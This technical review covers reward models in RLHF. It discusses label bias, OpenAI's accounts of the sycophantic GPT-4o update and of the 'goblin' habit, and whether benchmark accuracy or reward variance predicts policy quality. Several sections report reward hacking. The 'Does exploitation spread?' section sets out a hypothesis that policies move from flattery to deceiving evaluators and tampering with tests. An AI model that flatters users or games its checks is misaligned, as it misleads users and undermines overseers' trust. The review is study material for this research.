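The evidence on confident but wrong answers comes from separate experiments on reward models and policies. Labellers can't check every claim, so they may prefer an answer that sounds expert to one that is right. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a slight preference for jargon in the labels. When only one answer contained it, labellers chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models favoured jargon much more strongly, and their choices conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. The same was true of vague answers, which make many broad claims that are hard to prove wrong.

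Bharadwaj and colleagues studied jargon and vagueness, which are not the same as error, and they didn't train a policy. The evidence about trained policies comes from the 2024 experiment on misleading human evaluators, in which people accepted more wrong answers after ordinary RLHF. Together, the two studies make it plausible that policies learn to sound right where the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Stronger evidence would trace a particular error from the labels to the policy, as Shapira and colleagues did for sycophancy.

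### Two cases in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published accounts of two reward problems that reached users. In the more serious one, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy partly to the rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could worsen the effect in some cases. This was an early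 assessment, and OpenAI gave no measurements of each change's contribution.

Releasing the model was a failure of testing and judgement. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users. These user trials also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used, so they were poorly suited to finding an error in that reward. Meta ran a similar risk in its experiment with heart reactions, but it also tracked a separate helpfulness score.

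The other case was mostly harmless, but OpenAI has better evidence for its cause. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and later models used it even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for following the instructions of an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as ChatGPT produced without it.

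To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This directly shows a bias in the reward, whereas the explanation of the GPT-4o update rests more on inference. But OpenAI didn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the habit disappeared, or say whether a trained reward model produced the scores.

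### Does exploitation spread?

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, yet during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. A loop in the data may partly explain this. The policy's answers mentioned more creatures, and some of those answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not remove the behavior if the policy's earlier answers remain in the training data.

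More worryingly, learning one harmless exploit may make a policy more likely to deceive people or evade oversight. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens. In their account, a policy first learns surface tricks such as padding and flattery, then invents reasoning to support its answers, then exploits the weaknesses of whatever judges it, and finally tampers with the tests or tools around it. They suggest that a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task carries over from one task to the next.

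The survey cites experiments that support this explanation, but it is still a hypothesis. The studies of learned reward models described here offer little support for the later steps. Gao and colleagues, Bharadwaj and colleagues, and Shapira and colleagues didn't test whether exploiting one error led to unrelated misbehaviour. OpenAI's account is good evidence that a rewarded habit can spread to other prompts and later models, but the habit stayed the same. For conventional reward models, the evidence that learning to pad or flatter leads to deception is still weak.

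## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

A more accurate reward model produces a better policy up to a point. Reward models that rank answers badly produce poor policies, but once a reward model is reasonably accurate, extra accuracy only weakly predicts how well reinforcement learning will work. In one set of experiments, the three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling much better than it predicts those of reinforcement learning.

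### The assumption behind benchmarks

RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models, measures ranking accuracy on 2,985 prompts with two answers each. Developers who choose a reward model by its score on such a test assume that a model that ranks the test answers well will also train a good policy.

In one simple case they would be right. Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, that both are normally distributed, and that the test consists of random, correctly labelled pairs of the policy's own answers. The reward model then misranks a pair only when the difference between the two errors outweighs the difference in quality. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out how often this happens, and their formula simplifies to

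accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between scores and true quality. The gain at a given KL divergence is roughly proportional to ρ, so accuracy alone determines how much of a perfect reward model's gain the policy gets:

share of the perfect gain = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)).

| Ranking accuracy | Share of the perfect gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
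| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

Even in this ideal case, the benefit shrinks as accuracy rises. Going from 60% to 70% adds 28 percentage points to the gain, while going from 80% to 90% adds 14. The assumptions also fail in practice. Many reward model errors are systematic, the test answers usually come from other models, and some of the labels are wrong. Two reward models can therefore have the same accuracy even though one makes scattered mistakes and the other has a bias that a policy can exploit on every prompt.

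### Three experiments from 2024

Wen and colleagues tested in simulation whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they compared a policy optimised against the proxy with one optimised against the ground truth. If the policy optimised against the proxy gained 6 points of true reward and the other gained 10, using the proxy had achieved 60% of the possible gain.

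Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.64 under PPO without a KL penalty, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation in best-of-n results and about 40% in PPO results. Reward models with nearly equal accuracy could still produce very different policies. Picking the most accurate proxy also did not reliably produce the best policy. Under PPO, the average of 1/rank for that proxy's policy was 0.52, close to the 0.5 it would have scored by always coming second.

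The conditions favoured accuracy as a predictor of policy quality, because the ten reward models shared a starting network and differed only in how many labels the team had reversed. Public reward models differ in their networks, prompts, labellers and training settings.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. They used PPO to train T5 models, a small and now old family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The reward models judged relevance, factuality or completeness, and the result held for all three. The team varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps, which gave a range of 49% to 69% for relevance. They stopped a PPO run if the policy moved too far from its starting point.

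This is weak evidence that lower accuracy helps. Other reward models scored the final policies, and these scoring models were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models used in training. Small differences between policies could therefore reflect scoring errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models encourage overfitting, but they didn't test that explanation separately. They also list their use of only one dataset and one reward-model design as limitations.

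Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by direct preference optimisation, each with a different reward model, and compared them on Chatbot Arena using human votes instead of simulated judges. The table gives each policy's rating and how often its reward model preferred a verifiably correct answer to an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Policy's rating |
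|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *None (untouched policy)* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the starting policy. Those differences are within the error intervals of about 10 points either way, so the safe conclusion is that training did nothing useful. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting policy, a clearer difference that corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. Larger reward models didn't reliably produce better policies either. The 340-billion-parameter reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model produced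 a policy that scored 31 points higher than the 20-billion-parameter version's, despite being slightly less accurate on correctness.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' ratings. Frick and colleagues had chosen popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues raise this possibility because scores on RewardBench and a newer benchmark matched less closely for outside reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves.

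Accuracy on a different test predicted the policies' ratings much better. Frick and colleagues collected 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and the reward models' accuracy on these had a correlation of 0.77 with those ratings. The correlation reached 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt rather than by its average accuracy. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

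These two figures are encouraging but imprecise. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures across many categories, so the best result is probably partly due to luck. The test was also unusually well suited to the task, because its preferences, the votes that decided the ratings, and most of the training prompts came from the same website.

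### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released *RewardBench 2* in 2025 to make the test harder and check its predictions on a larger scale. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Most prompts came from real users and had never been published, so a reward model or policy is less likely to have trained on them. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

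When a question has several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It gets extra credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order.

The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. The team had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on demonstrations, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. This figure is far more precise than the one from Chatbot Arena because it is based on many more reward models. The benchmark's factuality questions were the best single predictor,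 and its mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

The correlation of 0.87 is partly due to the choice of a policy that still makes many avoidable mistakes. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but more of those policies' 16 answers were right, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked.

The results with PPO were different. The team trained the same Tulu policy with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. In the table, "same branch" means the reward model came from a Tulu model, and "other branch" means it came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

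| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-n result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same branch, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same branch, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Other branch | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same branch, deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores had no visible effect on the policy. The policy scored 60.2 when trained with the reward model that scored 49.8, and 59.8 when trained with the one that scored 68.5. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues had also found earlier that reward models of differing accuracy did about equally well in PPO.

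All nine results are close to the 60.3 that the same policy reached through direct preference optimisation on the Tulu preference data. That may be roughly the highest score this policy could reach on these tests with this kind of training. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the comparison would not show whether a more accurate reward model allowed longer training before quality fell.

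The three reward models in the last row, which Malik and colleagues trained on reversed preferences, show why accuracy still matters. The worst scored 6.1, far below the 25% that guessing would earn on most of the questions, and training with it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Another scored 22.1, close to guessing, and left the policy's score unchanged. The third scored 41.4 and raised the policy's score to 56.4, a gain about a third as large as the good reward models produced.

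### The lineage effect

The three most accurate reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and they were almost useless for PPO. One comparison largely isolates the starting model as the cause. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same combined preference data, with the same learning rate and one pass each, starting one from the Tulu policy and the other from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Instruct-based model scored 72.6 on the benchmark, against 68.0 for the Tulu-based one, and it also picked better answers in best-of-n sampling. But PPO raised the policy's score by 6.3 points with the Tulu-based model and by only 0.4 with the Instruct-based one.

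The two starting models both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and share a tokeniser, the component that splits text into word fragments, but they received different fine-tuning. If the effect is general, a reward model should come from the same branch of fine-tuning as the policy, not just the same model family.

Using PPO prompts that were unfamiliar to the reward model lowered scores less. Two of the Tulu-based reward models had been trained only on the Skywork preference data, while the PPO prompts came from the Tulu data. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, keeping more than half of the usual gain.

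The best-of-n results make the lineage effect harder to explain. The Llama-based reward models were the best of all 17 at choosing among the Tulu policy's answers, so they could evidently judge its writing. The problem appeared only when their scores were used to train the policy. Reward models may be biased towards answers from related language models. Malik and colleagues gave reward models 977 prompts with answers from eight language models, and found that each type of reward model ranked answers from its own base model, or from close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. They did not show that this caused the PPO failures. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers another kind of explanation, in which the harm from an error depends on how likely the policy is to write the misjudged answer.

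The evidence for this effect comes from three reward models, one policy and one alternative branch. The gap remained when the team repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, but nobody appears to have replicated the comparison directly. The Chatbot Arena experiment gives some reason for caution, because the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B left a Llama 3.1 8B policy no better than before, while the InternLM2 7B reward model, from an unrelated family, improved it by 26 points. This shows that shared lineage doesn't guarantee a good result and that a reward model from another family can work. It doesn't refute the effect, because the experiment used direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of answers and its reward models differed in many ways besides lineage.

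Developers still use public reward models to train finished products, as in *Rufus-Air*, but that recipe doesn't show how much better a reward model from the same lineage as the policy might have worked.

### Newer evidence

The study by Shang and colleagues comes closest to a wider test of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning. They trained four policies of 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with each of 13 public reward models that covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They ran each combination three times using RLOO and treated another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth.

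The rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's true gain stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative, even though the team measured accuracy on the training prompts and with the same ground truth used to judge the policies. A modified accuracy measure that ignores some harmless errors usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation didn't exceed 0.4 either. Results were similar when the team measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, used other training prompts, or had a GPT model judge the policies.

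With only 13 reward models per policy, a measured correlation of 0.4 could easily come from a true correlation of zero or 0.7. The consistency across policies and settings is more persuasive than any single figure. The results fit the lineage effect, since most of the reward models couldn't have shared a branch with any given policy, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate lineage from other differences.

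A more accurate judge can produce a worse policy even when every model belongs to one family. In the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, which used only Qwen3 models, judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge produced the better policy through online direct preference optimisation, which trains on fresh answers from the policy. At their peaks, the policies trained with verdict-only judges led by an average of 126 rating points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons.

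The same thing happened with checkpoints of a single judge. The team saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and the 79.2% accurate checkpoint trained a better policy than the final one. This resembles the accuracy paradox of 2024. Training a judge can still help its policy. Among verdict-only judges with 4 billion parameters, a trained judge took its policy to a peak rating of 961, compared with 476 for an untrained one.

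The ground truth may have influenced the comparison between the two kinds of judge, because it was a verdict-only Qwen3 model and may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues gave 80 pairs of stories to a different and much larger Qwen3 model, it preferred the verdict-only judges' policies in 42, close to an even split. The reversal is therefore well supported for this ground truth but may not hold for human readers.

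Two other experiments had similar results. Wang and colleagues, who built the Nemotron-Cascade models, found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a policy that did better on Arena Hard. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative judges had similar benchmark scores, but the policy trained with one improved steadily while the policy trained with the other collapsed.

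### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different methods and asked somewhat different questions. The table sets out the main differences.

| Study | Optimisation method | Reward models compared | Ground truth | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 10, differing in label noise | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | The same 10 | Another reward model | 0.64 |
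| Chen and colleagues | PPO | Different lengths of training | Separate reward models | Best in the middle |
| Frick and colleagues | Direct preference optimisation | 9 leading public models | Human votes | 0.77 on human preferences, negative on RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-n | 113 of widely varying quality | Scores on seven tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17, including 3 deliberately weak | Scores on nine tests | Flat among good models of the same branch |
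| Shang and colleagues | RLOO | 13 public models | Another reward model | Below 0.4 |
| Raychev and colleagues | Online direct preference optimisation | Judges with and without reasoning | A 32-billion-parameter judge | Reversed in 7 of 8 comparisons |

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts results depends a good deal on **the algorithm**. Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model almost exactly as a benchmark does, to choose among a few answers written by an unchanged model. In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers change in response to the scores, so the reward model soon has to judge answers unlike those it was tested on. Both studies that compared the two approaches directly found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results.

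**The range of reward models** in a study affects its answer just as much. Across all 17 of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is about 0.7, but it drops to about 0.2 without the one reward model that scored 6.1. A study that includes terrible reward models will find that accuracy matters, but a study of only the leading ones, which developers normally choose among, may find that it doesn't.

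Testing reward models on the policy's own answers, instead of the other models' answers used in benchmarks, doesn't seem to make the tests much better at predicting the policy's performance. When Wen and colleagues tried this, the rank correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error, and the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Shang and colleagues gave more weight to test answers that the policy was likely to write, but this didn't consistently help either. Neither experiment used fresh answers from the policy as it changed during training, which would be a more demanding test.

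The quality of the test answers had a clearer effect. Wen and colleagues ranked answers by their true reward and built tests from different parts of the ranking. The most informative tests for best-of-n compared a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one. This makes sense, since a policy that has improved a lot will rarely write the poor answers found in an easy benchmark.

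Testing the reward model on prompts from the same subject as the final task also helped predict results, but only for best-of-n. Accuracy on coding prompts was the best predictor of best-of-n results on coding, and the same was true of mathematics. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with the policy's results on mathematics, possibly because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to others.

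**The ground truth** can change the answer. A reward model can be good at spotting correct answers and poor at predicting which answers people like, or the reverse. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests how well reward models predict what a particular user wants. Both answers to each question are of good general quality, but only one covers the points that this user cares about. The best model they tested reached about 76% accuracy. They report that scores on this benchmark predicted the results of both best-of-n and PPO much better than scores on earlier benchmarks for personalised rewards did. The policies were judged by whether they covered the same kind of personal points, so a close match is not surprising. The result still supports testing a reward model on the kind of quality that the finished policy needs.

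### Choosing a reward model

For best-of-n sampling, it is sensible to pick the reward model that scores highest on a suitable benchmark. For reinforcement learning, a benchmark is more useful for rejecting bad candidates than for choosing among good ones. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, so a developer can quickly discard candidates that score near chance. A short training run with each of two good candidates is much better evidence for choosing between them than a difference of a few points on the benchmark.

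Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. The developer would train a new reward model from the policy's own branch, using the high-scoring model's preference data and settings, and include prompts like those planned for reinforcement learning. Few runs support the lineage effect, so this is a precaution and not a proven rule, but it costs little if the preference data is public.

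## What besides accuracy makes a reward model good for training?

A reward model also has to give clearly different scores to the answers that the policy writes. If those scores are nearly equal, policy gradient training can be extremely slow even when the answers are ranked perfectly. Some scoring errors ruin the policy, many have no effect, and a few speed up training. Both the spread of scores and the effects of errors depend on the policy as well as the reward model, which helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning so poorly.

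### Same ranking, different training

Suppose a policy writes each of four answers, A to D, 25% of the time. Two reward models rank A first and D last, but one gives the answers widely spaced scores and the other gives them scores that are close together.

| | Spread scores | Bunched scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.49 |
| D | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| Reward variance | 0.45 | 0.0005 |
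| Chance of A after one training step | 30.9% | 25.2% |

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to e^logit. A policy gradient step changes each logit by

step size × probability × (score − average score).

With a step size of 1, the spread scores raise A's logit by 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 in one step. The bunched scores raise it by only 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075, so the same increase takes about 30 steps.

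A KL penalty also limits how far the bunched scores can move the policy. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives A 99.8% of the time under the spread scores but only 33% under the bunched ones. Bunching doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

For the answers that a policy writes to one prompt, reward variance is the average squared difference between an answer's score and the mean score. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers. Unlike ranking accuracy, it depends on how far apart the scores are.

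The second reward model's scores for this policy's outputs could be bunched together even if both models used the whole range from −1 to 1, so the bunching isn't just a matter of units. The second model might give its lowest scores to gibberish that this policy never writes. Its scores would then look well spread on a benchmark that contained gibberish.

### Three theorems about speed

Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance makes training slow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

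c / (reward variance)^(1/3),

where the variance is the starting policy's, averaged over the training prompts. The constant c depends on the desired improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time 10 times longer. The bound applies to the ground-truth reward as well as the proxy reward.

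The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks along with the reward variance. A small initial gradient doesn't guarantee slow training, since the gradient could grow quickly after the first few steps. Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

For policies with a separate logit for each answer, the proof gives a stronger bound, with an exponent of 1/2 instead of 1/3. In the four-answer example, the bunched scores have 900 times less variance, so the minimum time is 30 times longer, which matches the difference in the first step.

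The theorem doesn't imply that high variance guarantees fast learning. However, *MMR1* (2025) proves that, in a basic form of policy gradient, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to that prompt's reward variance. The paper's method therefore favours training prompts on which rewards vary more.

The second theorem by Razin and colleagues shows that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the ground-truth reward arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. The slow reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. The fast one gives a single good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order, so training pushes the policy towards the good answer. How long this takes depends on how often the starting policy already writes that answer.

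These are extreme constructions. The full theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, so a developer can't predict from accuracy alone how fast the policy will improve. The theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training.

According to the third theorem, different starting policies need different reward models. Suppose answers A and B are both excellent. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and B once in 10,000 answers has a reward variance of 0.36 under the model that favours A, but only 0.0004 under the model that favours B. It therefore learns quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The result is reversed for a policy with the two probabilities swapped, even if both policies start with the same average quality.

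Low reward variance could explain part of the lineage effect, in which reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were good at picking the Tulu policy's best answers but barely improved the policy through PPO. A reward model that ranked the answers correctly but gave them almost equal scores would produce that pattern. This is a guess, and testing it would require measuring those models' reward variance.

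### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small and fairly old language model, with several reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and relabelled the public dataset UltraFeedback with it. They used about 33,000 of the prompts to train reward models and about 8,300 to train the language model with RLOO.

The five trained reward models differed in how many of their comparisons used the starting policy's own answers instead of those already in UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was the ground truth with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. This kept every ranking correct but left almost no variance in the scores on those prompts.

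| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

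To put all the reward models on the same scale, the team first scored 5,000 answers to 500 prompts with each model and adjusted each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a model's total variation that lies between answers to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts and can't help the policy learn which answer to prefer. By this measure, about three quarters of the ground truth's variation is useless for training.

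After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers. The best predictor was the average of reward variance and the reward model's combined accuracy on both kinds of answer, with a correlation of 0.94. This was early in training, when the policy had seen only half the prompts.

The policy learned much more slowly from the reward model with shrunken scores than from the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, it even gained more true reward from one of the imperfect reward models than from the ground truth.

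The lead didn't last, because with longer training the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models. In some cases it could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Accurate reward models also achieved the same gain with less KL divergence from the starting policy. The experiment therefore supports preferring high variance mainly for short runs, which are common in RLHF.

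The correlations come from only six reward models, so a correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy also had a correlation above 0.99 with each other, so their effects can't be separated in these models. The evidence that variance has its own effect comes from the perfectly accurate rewards. The model with shrunken scores is a rather artificial test, because half the training prompts contribute almost nothing to training. The comparison with the unaltered ground truth is more persuasive.

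Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy and several other changes. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of rewards | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
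| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance alone was a much weaker predictor in the repeats. The average of variance and accuracy predicted well in all but the last, where the five trained reward models had similar variances (0.69 to 0.76), so there was little difference to measure. Variance predicted the rise in the proxy reward much better, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98 across the five experiments. This fits the theory, because variance affects how fast the policy changes, while accuracy affects whether those changes improve the answers.

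### Public reward models and other policies

A second set of experiments used four public reward models and six policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model depended on the policy. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, an older Tulu reward model with a RewardBench score of 74.5 raised the ground-truth reward by 0.320. A newer Llama-based reward model with a score of 90.9 raised it by 0.278. For Pythia-2.8B, the Llama-based model produced the larger gain, 0.167 compared with 0.131 for the Tulu model.

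The same experiments show that high variance without accuracy is not enough. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score of the four reward models and the highest variance for every policy. It raised Pythia-2.8B's proxy reward by 0.583, about twice as much as the newer Llama-based reward model did, but raised the ground-truth reward by only 0.094, compared with 0.167 for the Llama-based model.

Reward variance also depends on how much training the policy has already had. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the four reward models had variances between 0.50 and 0.64 when the policy had been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. With the official Instruct version, which had been through much more training, the variances were between 0.26 and 0.34. The gains in true reward were also less than half as large, although the better-trained policy may have had less room to improve. A reward model reused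 on a stronger policy will probably give that policy's answers scores that are closer together.

### Why rescaling doesn't fix low variance

In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, multiplying all the scores by a constant did not change which reward models worked well, even though multiplying by 10 raises the variance by a factor of 100. They explain that training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise in that estimate as much as the signal.

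GRPO rescales scores automatically by subtracting the average score of the sampled answers to a prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. In the four-answer example, this would make the bunched scores as widely spread as the others. But suppose each score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. These errors account for less than 0.1% of the total variance in the spread scores but 44% in the bunched scores, where GRPO enlarges them along with the real differences.

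*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this problem. For a given amount of noise, the smallest possible error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to both the reward variance and the number of answers sampled per prompt. A prompt with 100 times less variance therefore needs 100 times as many answers to reach the same minimum error.

Experiments with a noisy reward model support the concern. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation improved the quality and variety of the policy's answers when a Bradley-Terry-style model supplied the reward. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes the same problem in image generation.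 Widely used image reward models give nearly equal scores to different pictures made from the same prompt. Normalisation enlarges the differences between these scores, and the image generator learns to optimise for them while the pictures get worse.

Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argues that dividing by the standard deviation can speed up learning by adapting the step size to each prompt. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, this method beat both no normalisation and a single scale for all prompts. The advantage appeared in the middle of training, when reward variance differed most between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, there was no statistically clear difference. Together, these results suggest that dividing by the standard deviation is useful when small score differences are reliable and risky when they are mostly noise.

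A better solution would be to train the reward model to separate answers more clearly. Razin and colleagues suggest aiming for a larger margin between its scores for the better and worse answers, but they leave open how best to do this.

Combining scores can also reduce variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) analyses rewards that average several written criteria into one number. If the criteria are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average of two has half the variance of either one, because an answer that does well on one often does badly on the other. The average of four has a quarter of the variance. The average may still be the right measure of quality, but it gives the policy a weaker signal than each criterion would separately.

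### Errors that harm, do nothing or help

Reward variance is measured across all of a policy's likely answers. Shang and colleagues instead study how individual reward errors affect training. They identify five kinds of error with different effects, whereas ranking accuracy counts every misordered pair as equally bad.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best answer | Harmful: the policy can learn to give the bad answer |
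| A common bad answer scores above average but below the best answer | Harmful: the policy can stall on the bad answer |
| An answer other than the best gets a wrong score that is below average | Usually benign: training pushes the answer down anyway |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign: the answer has almost no influence |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy doesn't stall on the mediocre answer |

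The average in the table is the policy's average proxy reward at the start of training. The update rule from the four-answer example explains all five effects. An answer's logit rises only while its score is above the policy's current average, and the size of the change is proportional to the answer's probability.

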